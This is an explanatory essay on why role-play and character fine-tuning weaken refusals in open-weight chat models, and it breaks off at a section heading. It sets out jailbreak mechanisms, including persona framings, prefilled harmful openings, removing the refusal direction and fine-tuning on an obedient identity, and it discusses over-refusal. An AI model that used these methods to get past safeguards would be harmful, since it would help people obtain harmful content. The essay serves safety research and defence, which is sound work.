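# Why role-play weakens refusals in open-weight language models, and how model size, model choice and sampling settings matter

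## How chat models learn to refuse, and what role-play asks of them

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo are well-known families. Their developers train the chat versions to refuse harmful requests. A refusal here means any reply that declines the request, whether in the voice of an assistant or a character.

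Many people use these models for role-play by giving the model a character and a scene, then talking to the character. In role-play, the models often refuse fewer harmful requests than they do as plain assistants. The reasons start with how models learn to refuse.

### From predicting text to answering requests

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is therefore a product over its tokens:

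P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Chat models continue a sequence of tokens, just as models without chat training do. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, calls this the critical insight for understanding chat models.

Training begins with pretraining on a huge body of text. For Olmo 3, whose makers published the data and the intermediate models along with the final ones, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report up to 5.9 trillion tokens of it. The product is a base model, which has no settled habit of refusing. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, put the harmful requests of a public test set, SORRY-Bench, to the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at each stage of its training, and another model judged the answers. The base model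 gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests. (The other 61% were not all refusals. A reply that wanders off the subject also counts as safe.)

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers collect requests paired with good replies and adjust the parameters to make each token in those replies more probable. For harmful requests, the good reply is a refusal. Olmo 3's plain chat version was trained on 2,152,112 such prompts, of which 110,295 (about 5%) came from three safety datasets. Another model often writes the refusals. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote one set for the experiments in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), where it was instructed to refuse clearly and redirect the user to something legitimate. After the supervised stage, Olmo 3's unsafe rate in the test by Latif and colleagues was 3.0%.

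Then comes preference training, which uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one better and one worse. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns to predict which reply people prefer, and the chat model's parameters then shift toward replies that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. For a harmful prompt x with a preferred refusal r and a rejected harmful answer h, it minimises

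−log σ( β [ log P(r | x)/P₀(r | x) − log P(h | x)/P₀(h | x) ] ),

where P₀ is the model before this stage, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds to the gap. The loss falls as the refusal gains probability relative to the harmful answer. To make such pairs, the researchers behind *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) sampled three answers to each harmful prompt from the model itself and added one refusal that a system instruction had forced, so there was always a refusal to prefer.

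Further training can weaken a model's refusals. Olmo 3's unsafe rate rose during preference training, and after a last round of reinforcement learning it was 3.9%, still higher than after the supervised stage. This may be because many of its preference pairs compare a large model's reply with a small model's, which favours general quality rather than refusal specifically.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) goes further, arguing that safety training of this kind only shifts probability among things the model can already do, so the model becomes unlikely to produce harmful text but is still able to. How a model is taught to refuse also affects its internal computation. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) taught refusal to a Llama, a Gemma and a Qwen model using plain examples, examples with reasoning, and preferences, and found that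 the examples with reasoning produced a distinct internal computation in all three models. Open-weight models therefore don't share a single refusal mechanism, and there is no reason to expect role-play to weaken refusals equally in all of them.

### The chat template and the character card

A chat model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens. The chat template builds this sequence from a list of messages, using marker tokens to show who is speaking. The usual roles are user, assistant and system. System messages give instructions at the start of the chat. In most templates, the sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Markers differ between models, even between chat models trained from the same base model.

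That opening marker matters for refusal because refusals in training come straight after it. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, inserted it a second time partway through replies. A linear classifier applied to the model's internal activations at the inserted marker distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy. Most models with good safety training stopped the harmful reply and refused when they continued from the inserted marker.

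The system prompt is the text in the system role, and it can set a persona, the character that the model presents. In an example from Hugging Face's guide, the system prompt tells a small chat model to answer in the style of a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The model answered in pirate dialect that helicopters are flying machines and nobody can eat one, so the persona changed the wording of the answer but not its substance.

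Role-players do the same thing at greater length. A character card is a reusable description of a character's name, temperament, history and manner of speech, often with an opening scene and some sample dialogue. Role-play software puts the card into the prompt, usually the system prompt. *Beware of Your Po!* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does much the same in its experiments, placing a role's profile and background there. The card doesn't change the model's parameters, but it does change which words are most likely to come next. After two pages about a pirate captain, the most likely words are ones the captain would say, even though the marker may still read "assistant".

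Two things the model has learned now conflict. Role-play calls for a reply that stays in character and keeps the scene moving, but the stock refusal starts with an apology from an AI assistant, which is out of character for a pirate.

### Why the first few words matter so much

In many models, safety training mostly affects the start of a reply, so the competition matters more than it would if the training governed the whole reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared the probabilities that Llama 2 and Gemma chat models and their base models gave to each token in harmful answers. The probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that.

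On a test set of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Much of the model's safety depends on these openings. When Qi and colleagues started the base model's reply with a short apology and refusal, its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, even though it had received no safety training. It had already learned from its training text how refusals usually continue. Harmful openings have the opposite effect. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model produced harmful replies in 42.1% of cases, compared with almost none normally.

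A harmless stand-in shows the arithmetic. Suppose a model has learned not to give away the endings of mystery novels. If its reply opens with a refusal, it lets the ending slip 2% of the time. If the reply opens any other way, it gives the ending away 90% of the time. As a plain assistant it opens with a refusal in 97% of replies, so the chance of a spoiler is

0.97 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.90 ≈ 0.046.

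Now a card turns the model into a gossiping innkeeper, who likes to begin "Ah, sit down, friend". Refusal openings drop to 60%, and the chance becomes

0.60 × 0.02 + 0.40 × 0.90 ≈ 0.37.

The numbers are invented, but the structure is the one Qi and colleagues describe. Spoilers became eight times as common, even though the way the model continues a reply once it has begun did not change. A real persona could change the other two numbers as well. For example, an innkeeper can say "Ah, sit down, friend" and then keep the secret.

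Qi and colleagues attribute the limited effect of this training to the data. People who write example replies do not naturally write ones that start to help with something harmful and then stop. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own replies, and once nearly all of them open with a refusal, it rarely has a harmful opening to recover from.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on how models learn. In supervised fine-tuning, the upward push on the correct next token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. Once "I cannot" is in place, the base model can already predict much of the rest, so p is high and there is little left to learn. Their proof assumes that p comes close to 1, but in their measurements on two Llama base models it climbs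 steeply after the opening and levels off around 0.5. The later tokens should therefore receive a weaker push but not a negligible one, so the measurements support a weaker version of the mechanism than the theorem describes.

Those findings are mostly about models from 2023 and 2024, but they largely still hold. Zhang and colleagues found that 25 tokens of a harmful answer were enough to cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% across several open-weight families, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) could still usually recognise refusals by newer Qwen and Gemma models from the first few tokens.

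But shallowness comes from the usual training recipe, and other training can reduce it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary requests plus 256 harmful ones whose example replies begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal, and the 42.1% fell to 2.8%. Compared with standard DPO, the staged preference training in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) nearly tripled the suppression of unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports a similarly lasting change from training a model to reason about safety. Refusals should weaken less in models trained in these ways when a persona changes the opening line.

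### Three replies in a villain's voice

"The model stopped refusing" can describe quite different events. In a mild example, a user asks a model playing a villainous pirate captain how to read a flatmate's private messages without her finding out.

In one reply, the captain gloats that he has spies in every port, that no letter crosses the sea unread, and that the flatmate should tremble. He sounds like a villain, but the reply contains nothing anyone could use on a phone.

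In another, the captain scoffs that he robs galleons, not ladies' letters, and that a sailor with a grievance should say it to her face. This reply is a refusal because it doesn't fulfill the request, even though it contains no apology or mention of being an AI.

In the last reply, the captain explains between oaths how to get into the flatmate's actual account and cover the traces. This is harmful compliance, meaning real help with a harmful request, and the instructions would still work without the oaths. Only this reply is a safety failure, because only it gives the user a means of harming someone outside the story. A nasty character is not sufficient for a harmful reply, nor is it necessary. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a model plays Po, the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, and the character's playful tone ends up justifying harmful actions.

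The distinction affects what the statistics mean. A refusal rate is the share of a stated set of requests that a model refuses. Zhang and colleagues detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", a method that could easily miss the captain's scorn. If a card turns an assistant's refusals into gloating, the measured rate may therefore fall even though the model still declines and no one is worse off. Latif and colleagues use a better test for this purpose, asking their judge whether the text gives "substantive assistance" toward the harmful request. That test classifies the captain's three speeches correctly.

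### Refusing too much

Safety training can also err in the opposite direction by making a model refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. The training data for *WildGuard* (2024), a moderation model, include a request for Captain Ahab's social security number. The request looks like a privacy violation but is harmless because Ahab is a character in *Moby-Dick*. On XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless ones with alarming wording, Zhang and colleagues found that Google's Gemma-2-9B-it refused 14.0% of the harmless prompts.

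One source of the problem is lopsided data. *How I Aligned Your Model* describes adding short harmless requests to the training set because short requests like "write this" or "explain that" would otherwise have appeared in the safety data almost only with refusals. A model trained on such data can learn to refuse requests because of their form.

Role-players have good reason to object when a model refuses harmless requests. Fiction is full of murder, theft and deceit, and a model that reacts to the vocabulary will refuse to write an ordinary crime story. It also tends to refuse in the assistant's voice, which breaks character and stops the scene. Role-play is especially prone to these refusals because people also use fictional framing to disguise harmful requests. Two of the test sets in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) consist of harmless prompts with the same surface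 structure as these disguised requests. A model trained hard to refuse the disguised requests may also refuse honest stories. Someone who looks for a model that "refuses less" may only want to avoid these mistaken refusals, but may get a model that also complies with more harmful requests.

Five factors could lower refusals in role-play. The persona in the prompt may do so, perhaps by weakening the refusal direction, a direction in the model's internal activations whose strength tracks and influences whether it refuses. Further training on dialogue written in character may also lower refusals. The model may be too small. The choice of model may matter, either because its whole family had light safety training or because it is a community version, a copy modified by someone other than the developer. Sampling settings may also contribute, since a high temperature makes improbable opening words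 more likely. A typical role-play setup combines several of these factors, running a small community version, further trained on character dialogue, with a long character card at a high temperature. If that setup answers a question the original assistant would have declined, the answer alone doesn't show which change was responsible or how much each contributed.

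## How a persona in the prompt changes refusal

A character card does not change the model's parameters, so if it prevents a refusal, it must do so while the model is reading the prompt or starting its reply.

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, measured how much role-play reduces refusals in four open-weight chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model harmful requests from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench. Every request was presented plainly and then inside four role-play framings, which surrounded it with a character, a scene and instructions. Depending on the model and the test set, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the plain requests. Inside the framings, the average refusal rate was between 0% and 10.4%.

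These figures have two weaknesses. First, the plain requests came with a short system message about being a helpful assistant, and the framed ones didn't. Gemma's template has no system role, so neither kind of request included the message, but its refusals on AdvBench still fell from 52.7% to 4.2%. The missing message therefore can't fully explain the drop. Second, the researchers counted refusals with a keyword rule for three of the models. They later reran those three with the same system-message policy throughout and another language model as the judge. The average refusal rate fell from 78.0% to 4.4%, and harmful compliance rose from 13.9% to 80.2%.

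### Where refusal shows up inside a model

A model turns each token into a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B) and passes the list through a stack of layers (32 in that model). In each layer, an attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part processes each token's numbers separately. Both parts add their results to the list, so the list is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Its values at a given layer are the activations. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into probabilities for the next token.

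In these models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. The activations at the request therefore reflect the request and whatever came earlier, while the activations at the marker that opens the assistant's turn can reflect the whole prompt.

A direction is another list of the same length. Multiplying it with the activations number by number and adding up the results shows how far the activations point that way. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction for refusal in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations at the template tokens after the instruction, and subtracted:

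r = (mean activation, harmful instructions) − (mean activation, harmless instructions).

Adding the direction r to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction made the models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. The direction therefore influences refusal as well as correlating with it.

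Later work suggests the single direction is a useful simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 groups of refusals, including safety refusals and refusals of tasks the model can't do, and found that they point different ways. Steering a model along any of them still produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

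A model might stop refusing because it no longer represents a request as harmful, or it might still do so and answer anyway. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Jiachen Zhao and colleagues, 2025) separated the two. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Zhao's team found a harmfulness direction at the request and a refusal direction at the tokens after it. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get an answer the model would normally refuse, suppressed the refusal while the internal sign of harm remained.

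In contrast, the earlier *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that successful jailbreaks lowered the harm signal at the end of the request in most of the models. The two findings may describe different jailbreaks. *HARC* (2026) compared several and found that a well-known persona prompt lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal unchanged, while an attack disguised as a coding task lowered both. The two signals were also separable only at some layers.

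A study that measures harm at a single token may partly be measuring how the request ends. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured a harm direction at the last token of each request, and in 71 of 75 training runs the result depended largely on which token that was.

### The harm signal survives and the refusal signal fades

Chowdhury and colleagues reduced that problem by averaging activations over all the tokens of the request and by pairing every harmful request with a harmless one that had the same topic, grammar and output format. A mild example would be a guide to reading a flatmate's messages secretly, paired with a guide to sharing messages with a flatmate who has agreed. Subtracting the activations for one request from those for the other cancels whatever the two have in common.

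They computed this harmful-minus-harmless difference once for plain requests, giving r, and once for the same requests inside a framing, giving δ. Their score compares the two:

ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r).

A score of 1 means the difference is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means none of it remains along that direction. The score is called harmfulness retention when measured over the tokens of the request, and refusal transfer when measured over the tokens that open the assistant's turn.

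They then looked at harmful requests that a model had refused when asked plainly. When the framing overturned the refusal, harmfulness retention on AdvBench was between 0.75 and 0.80 in three models, averaged over the last quarter of the layers, but refusal transfer was only 0.09 to 0.14. When the model kept refusing, transfer was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30. The pattern was the same on HarmBench, with somewhat higher scores. The fourth model, Qwen3-14B, refused nothing inside the framings, so it had no refusals to compare.

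The score is the length of δ divided by the length of r, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. In Llama-3.1-8B on AdvBench, δ at the request was 99% as long as r, with a cosine of 0.81. At the start of the assistant's turn, δ was only 29% as long as r and pointed further from the usual direction, with a cosine of 0.47.

The architecture explains some of the contrast between the two positions, because instructions placed after the request can't alter the activations at the request. The comparison between overturned and surviving refusals is better evidence because both readings come from the same position. The result held when the researchers used one common reference direction for both groups and when they dropped framings with few surviving refusals.

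They also tested cause and effect by adding the missing difference back at the start of the assistant's turn, with the prompt unchanged. In Llama, the best setting restored every overturned refusal in all four framings and on both test sets. This result is optimistic because they measured the correction on the same requests they used to build it. In Qwen3, the correction raised the refusal rate by 99.2 percentage points in one framing and by 0.2 in another. The weakened signal seems to cause lost refusals, but this correction doesn't capture the cause in every framing.

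### Persona, scene and instructions depend on each other

Chowdhury and colleagues split each framing into a persona, a scene, and instructions about the task and answer format, then tested all eight combinations to find out which part affects refusal. The table gives averages over Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, both test sets and all four framings. "Other" covers safe discussion, off-topic replies and fragments with too little content to be useful.

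| Around the harmful request | Harmful compliance | Refusal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.9% | 78.0% | 8.1% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% | 9.0% |
| Scene | 19.3% | 64.0% | 16.7% |
| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% | 9.0% |
| Persona and scene | 50.5% | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% | 8.8% |
| Scene and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% | 15.4% |

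A persona alone raised harmful compliance by only 3.7 percentage points, compared with 5.4 for a scene and 12.5 for instructions. These three effects add up to 21.6 points, but the complete framing raised harmful compliance by 66 points.

Adding percentage points can mislead, because the same influence changes a rate more when the rate starts near 50% than when it starts near 0% or 100%. Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), correct for this. If the three separate effects added up on that scale, the complete framing would produce harmful compliance of about 41%, a rough estimate because it is calculated from averages. The actual rate was nearly twice as high, so the parts reinforce each other.

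Persona plus scene and scene plus instructions left almost identical refusal rates, but the second combination produced 15 points more harmful compliance.

The labels are the weak point of this experiment. Across all four models, the judge marked 9,302 of 58,496 replies as uncertain, and no one has checked a representative sample of the labels by hand. The researchers calculated what would happen if every uncertain label were wrong in the least favourable way. Adding a scene to instructions, or instructions to a scene, would still raise harmful compliance, but the extra effect of adding a persona to both could vanish or reverse.

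Besides a persona, a character card usually has an opening scene and often some rules for how to reply, so the lower rows of the table are probably a better guide to role-play than the row for a persona alone. However, the framings in the table gave the model a professional role and asked for detailed output. A casual character, such as an innkeeper who chats about the weather, is much less likely to weaken refusals.

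The differences between the rows may also help explain why studies disagree about how well role-play works as a jailbreak. Role-play was among the most effective framings in a 32-model comparison, discussed again under parameter count. But *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) found that role-play prompts got harmful or partly harmful replies only 14.0% of the time across seven open-weight models, compared with 7.7% for direct requests and 53.4% for hypothetical scenarios. Many of its role-play prompts simply told the model to be a character without restrictions, which is close to the persona-only row.

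### The distance from the assistant

The assistant is also a character, which developers train the model to play by default. *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) found directions in a model's activations for character traits such as sycophancy and malice, and showed that steering along them can strengthen or weaken a trait. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher et al., 2026) extended the approach from traits to whole characters.

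Researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost. They used five system prompts and 240 questions for each role, and averaged the activations over the replies in which the model fully took on the role. They then found the main dimension along which the roles differ. In all three models, the default assistant sits near one end of it, together with roles such as reviewer and consultant, while bards, ghosts and tricksters sit towards the other end. The assistant axis is the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the fully played roles.

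In one experiment, Qwen 3 32B received a role and an unrelated question in the first turn, then a harmful question in the second. The further its first reply was from the assistant persona, the more often its second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance therefore accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation, and much of the rest may depend on the character. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. Models close to the assistant persona very rarely gave harmful replies.

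Lu and colleagues also used 1,100 jailbreak prompts that assign the model a persona likely to comply. These got harmful replies 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for similar questions without a persona. Steering the activations towards the assistant reduced harmful replies significantly but raised refusals only slightly, and only in some models. The models mostly still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. For example, a model cast as a violent environmental extremist suggested organising a boycott. Counting only refusals would miss most of this improvement.

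Part of the axis exists before chat training. When the researchers steered two base models along it, the models increasingly completed sentences about themselves in the voice of therapists, consultants and other helpful people. Chat training seems to build the assistant from characters the model had already learned from its training text, and a card can evoke other characters learned from that text.

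### Strengthening a persona directly

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, changed the persona of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by altering the models' activations instead of the prompt. They found a direction for a compliant persona by comparing activations under system prompts that called for compliance with activations under prompts that called for the opposite. They then strengthened that direction while each model responded to 313 harmful prompts.

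Adding a persona to the prompt lowered Llama's refusal rate from 97.4% to 1.6%. Removing the persona component brought the rate back to 96.8%, while removing a random direction left it at 1.6%. The effect was weaker in Qwen, where the persona lowered the refusal rate from 69.0% to 31.9% and removing the persona component brought it back to 67.1%.

The recovery to 96.8% is unsurprising, because Zhong and Li removed the component at the same layer where they had added it, which largely undid their own change. Removing it two layers later is a harder test, and Llama's refusals came back to 85.9%. They came back to only 49.8% when the component was removed four layers later, and removing it two layers before the addition did nothing, as expected. The results support the claim that this component suppresses refusal. They are weaker evidence that persona naturally acts on refusal within a narrow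 band of late layers, because the choice of where to add the component partly determines where removing it can restore refusals.

Of Llama's altered replies, 42% complied and 56% were degenerate, meaning incoherent or only partly responsive. (The section on testing discusses how to label such replies.) One automated judge classed 41.9% of the replies as unsafe, while a second, which used a stricter score of useful harmful content, put attack success on the same replies at 7.0%. Someone who saw only that the refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6% would greatly overestimate the harm.

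This kind of steering is also much blunter than a character card. It shows that a persona component can switch off refusal in these two models, but it does not show how much of that component an ordinary card adds.

### Do persona and refusal point in opposite directions?

A persona is unlikely to weaken refusal mainly by pushing the activations in the direction opposite to refusal. Zhong and Li measured the cosine between the persona and refusal directions, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. They found −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, fairly close to right angles, and concluded that direct cancellation can't explain the lost refusals. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because their push along the persona direction was large, and a large push subtracts something from refusal even at a cosine of −0.18.

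Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) got quite different numbers in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* when they measured the direction that a role-play framing adds to a harmful prompt. In the residual stream, this direction's cosine with the refusal direction was +0.65 in Llama-3.1-8B and +0.74 in Mistral-7B, so the framing moved the activations *towards* refusal. In three models that use recurrent processing instead of attention, the cosine was between −0.30 and −0.49. For Llama and Mistral, the cosine was close to zero when measured in the attention output, before that output is added to the residual stream.

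Both studies used Llama-3.1-8B, so the choice of model can't explain the whole disagreement. Zhong and Li use "persona direction" for a disposition to comply, which they isolated, while Bosco and Srinivasan use it for everything a role-play framing adds. The model may classify a framing that resembles known jailbreaks as suspicious in itself, which would explain the positive values. Whether a persona opposes refusal therefore depends on the persona, the model and the point in the computation being measured.

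The assistant axis is nearly orthogonal to the refusal direction. Zhong and Li measured the cosine between them as −0.12 in Llama and −0.06 in Qwen. If the same holds in the larger models that Lu and colleagues studied, it may explain why steering those models towards the assistant produced harmless answers more often than refusals.

### Is the model just following the more specific instruction?

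A simpler explanation is that the model may follow the prompt's specific instructions, such as staying in the scene and answering in a certain format, over its general policy of refusing. This explanation doesn't involve characters.

Some of the evidence fits well with the idea that a model does what its prompt asks. In the table above, instructions had the largest effect of any single part. A model that follows its prompt should also refuse more when told to act as a safety monitor. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a system prompt that gave the model this role raised its refusal rate on a set of jailbreak prompts from 53.2% to 70.9%.

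Other results are harder to explain this way. With the same instructions in place, adding a persona raised harmful compliance from 26.4% to 50.9%, although the persona text also described an assignment, which could count as a further instruction. The angel and demon results fit the simple explanation less well, because their role prompts described who the model should be and the difference appeared on a later question unrelated to the first. The model seems to have filled in what such a character would do.

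*Persistent Personas?* (2025) provides the strongest counterevidence. At the start of a conversation, models with an assigned persona answered more harmful queries than the same models without one, but also refused more harmless queries. If personas only made models more obedient, both kinds of refusal should fall. As the conversations went on, the models with personas refused more harmful queries, approaching the rate of the models without personas. In conversations that focused on the persona, refusals of harmless queries also increased.

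The internal evidence suggests that more than one process is involved. Chowdhury and colleagues looked for the parts of Llama that carry the effects of the scene and of the instructions. When they reset three attention heads (units that each gather information from earlier tokens) to the outputs they would have had without the scene, harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points. For the instructions, the most effective site they tested was a feed-forward part in an earlier layer, which accounted for 33.3 points. They also tested whether the three attention heads respond to being told to act something out rather than analyse it, but the result changed with the wording.

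The model's tendency to follow instructions probably explains much of a persona's effect on refusal, especially when the prompt specifies the answer's form in detail. It doesn't explain why the same persona can make a model less likely to refuse some requests and more likely to refuse others.

### Repairs and reminders

Chowdhury and colleagues tried to restore the internal signal that role-play may weaken. They shifted the model's activations at the start of the assistant's turn towards their average without the scene, and tested this edit on requests they had not used to construct it. When the prompt had a scene and instructions but no persona, harmful compliance fell by 54.5 points in Llama and 71.7 in Gemma. But refusals of the matching harmless requests rose by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, so the edit mostly made Gemma refuse everything. When the prompt also had a persona,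 the same kind of edit cut harmful compliance by only 14.1 points in Llama and had no effect in Qwen3.

Bosco and Srinivasan found that strengthening refusal isn't enough while the persona stays in the prompt. They strengthened the refusal direction in Falcon-Mamba, one of the recurrent models, during a role-play attack. Of 200 replies, 169 then opened with a disclaimer, but some went on to help, and the judge still rated 30.0% harmful. In Mistral, the same treatment raised the rate of harmful replies from 63.5% to 78.0%. This complicates the idea that safety training is shallow and the first few words mostly determine the outcome. The persona remains in the context after the disclaimer and can still bring the reply back into character.

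Strengthening the refusal direction and weakening the persona direction together worked better than doing either alone. Under a strong persona attack, Mistral gave harmful replies 97.0% of the time. Strengthening refusal alone reduced this to 77.0%, weakening the persona alone reduced it to 96.0%, and doing both reduced it to 5.0%. The combined edit worked only at the attention output, where the two directions are nearly at right angles. In the residual stream they overlap, so removing the persona also removed the added refusal. Against an ordinary role-play prompt, a version of the combined edit reduced Mistral's harmful replies only from 86.0% to 51.0%.

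The edit switches on only when a separate classifier flags the prompt as harmful, so it didn't make the model refuse additional harmless prompts in the role-play tests. But a fixed refusal message triggered by the same classifier protected the model just as well, so the edit is more useful for understanding refusal than for defending a model.

Lu and colleagues took a gentler approach, activation capping, which changes the activations only when they fall below a set point on the assistant axis and then raises them to that point. In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, this cut harmful replies to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. None of these tests measures role-play. The set point lies near the assistant's typical value, so capping probably pulls harmless characters such as a ghost or a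 pirate back towards the assistant along with the extremist, which would be a serious drawback for role-players.

The easiest remedy is a reminder in the system prompt to refuse harmful requests whatever the persona or framing. Niloy and Rahaman tested such a reminder on 20 prompts, half of them role-play and half requests in disguised spelling or code. The attack success rate, the share of prompts that got a reply counted as harmful, fell from 50% to 10% in Mistral-7B and from 45% to 5% in Llama-3.1-8B.

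With 20 prompts, those final rates represent only two replies and one reply, and the researchers sampled only one reply per prompt. They also scored this test with a keyword rule that is known to miss refusals written with a curly apostrophe and count them as successful attacks. Over their full set of 250 prompts, Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate was 40.8% under this rule, but 18.4% when a language model judged the content. Llama's starting rate of 45% is therefore probably too high, and the reminder's true benefit is probably smaller than 40 points. When judged by content, only 6% of the role-play prompts in the full set worked on Llama, compared with 62% on Mistral, so a reminder had much less room to improve Llama's results.

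Anyone who runs an open-weight model can write its system prompt, so a reminder helps only if that person wants it there. Niloy and Rahaman didn't measure how much over-refusal the reminder caused.

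## How training on character dialogue weakens refusal

Role-play fine-tuning trains a chat model further on dialogue written in character. This changes the model's parameters, so any effect on refusals persists under every later prompt, whereas a system prompt stops having an effect once it is deleted.

### What one training step does

Training on character dialogue usually uses the same supervised method that developers use to make chat models. For a prompt x and an in-character reply y, it reduces the loss −log P(y | x). At each position, a training step raises the score of the example's next token and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to that token's probability. Suppose a user asks a boastful character for a cake recipe, and the example reply opens with "Ha!". The step makes "Ha!" more likely and "Sure" less likely. It barely lowers the score of "I cannot", because the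 model already gives a refusal almost no probability when the request is for a cake recipe.

Training on character dialogue weakens refusals on prompts outside the training data. The model uses the same parameters for every request, so a change that makes "Ha!" more likely after a question about cake can also make it more likely after a harmful request, where the main alternative is a refusal. Including harmful requests paired with refusals in the data would counteract this. Without them, losing refusals doesn't raise the training loss, so training doesn't correct the change. In models whose safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply, learning a new way to open replies may be enough to weaken refusals.

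How much a model's refusal rate falls depends on how firmly it refused before training. As an invented example, suppose it refuses one harmful request 97% of the time and another 99.9% of the time, or log-odds of about 3.5 and 6.9. If training lowers both log-odds by 3, the refusal rates become 62% and 98%. The same training can therefore cause a large drop on a test set of borderline requests and almost none on a set of blatant ones.

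At least four things could cause such a shift, separately or together. The model may forget how to refuse, in which case any training without refusals should weaken them, along with other abilities that go unpractised. The content of the replies may matter, since a model can learn to comply from characters who go along with everything and to refuse from characters who decline. The style may also matter. If a warm or immersive tone is to blame, rewriting the same replies in a neutral tone should remove the effect. Finally, the training may shift the model's default persona, in which case training on villains should weaken refusals more than training on heroes, and the change should show up on questions unrelated to the training data.

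### Harmless data was enough in 2023

In an early experiment, training weakened refusal even though the data had nothing to do with characters. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass on each of three ordinary datasets. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains conversations about images. GPT-4 then rated the model's replies to harmful instructions from 1 to 5. The share of replies given the worst rating rose from 0.3% to 16.1% after Alpaca, from 0.6% to 12.1% after Dolly, and from 0% to 18.8% after LLaVA-Instruct. The researchers used the same system prompt before and after training, so a change of prompt can't explain the increases.

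Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more, but extra passes over the data did not always. These results are consistent with forgetting, but a test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, fits less well. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised its rate of harmful replies from 5.5% to 31.8%. Mixing 250 safety examples into the data lowered the rate to 21.8%, but using 1,000 did no better, at 22.1%. If the model only lacked practice at refusing, the additional 750 should have helped, though the examples may have covered the wrong kinds of harm.

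Qi, Zeng and colleagues deliberately tried to weaken Llama 2's refusals by training it on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity. None of the examples contained anything harmful, but the model's rate of harmful responses rose from 0% to as much as 72.1%. The identity prompt alone did not get past the original model's refusals. Training on a persona can therefore weaken refusals much more than prompting with the same persona, at least when the training is designed to do so.

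### Ninety-five characters

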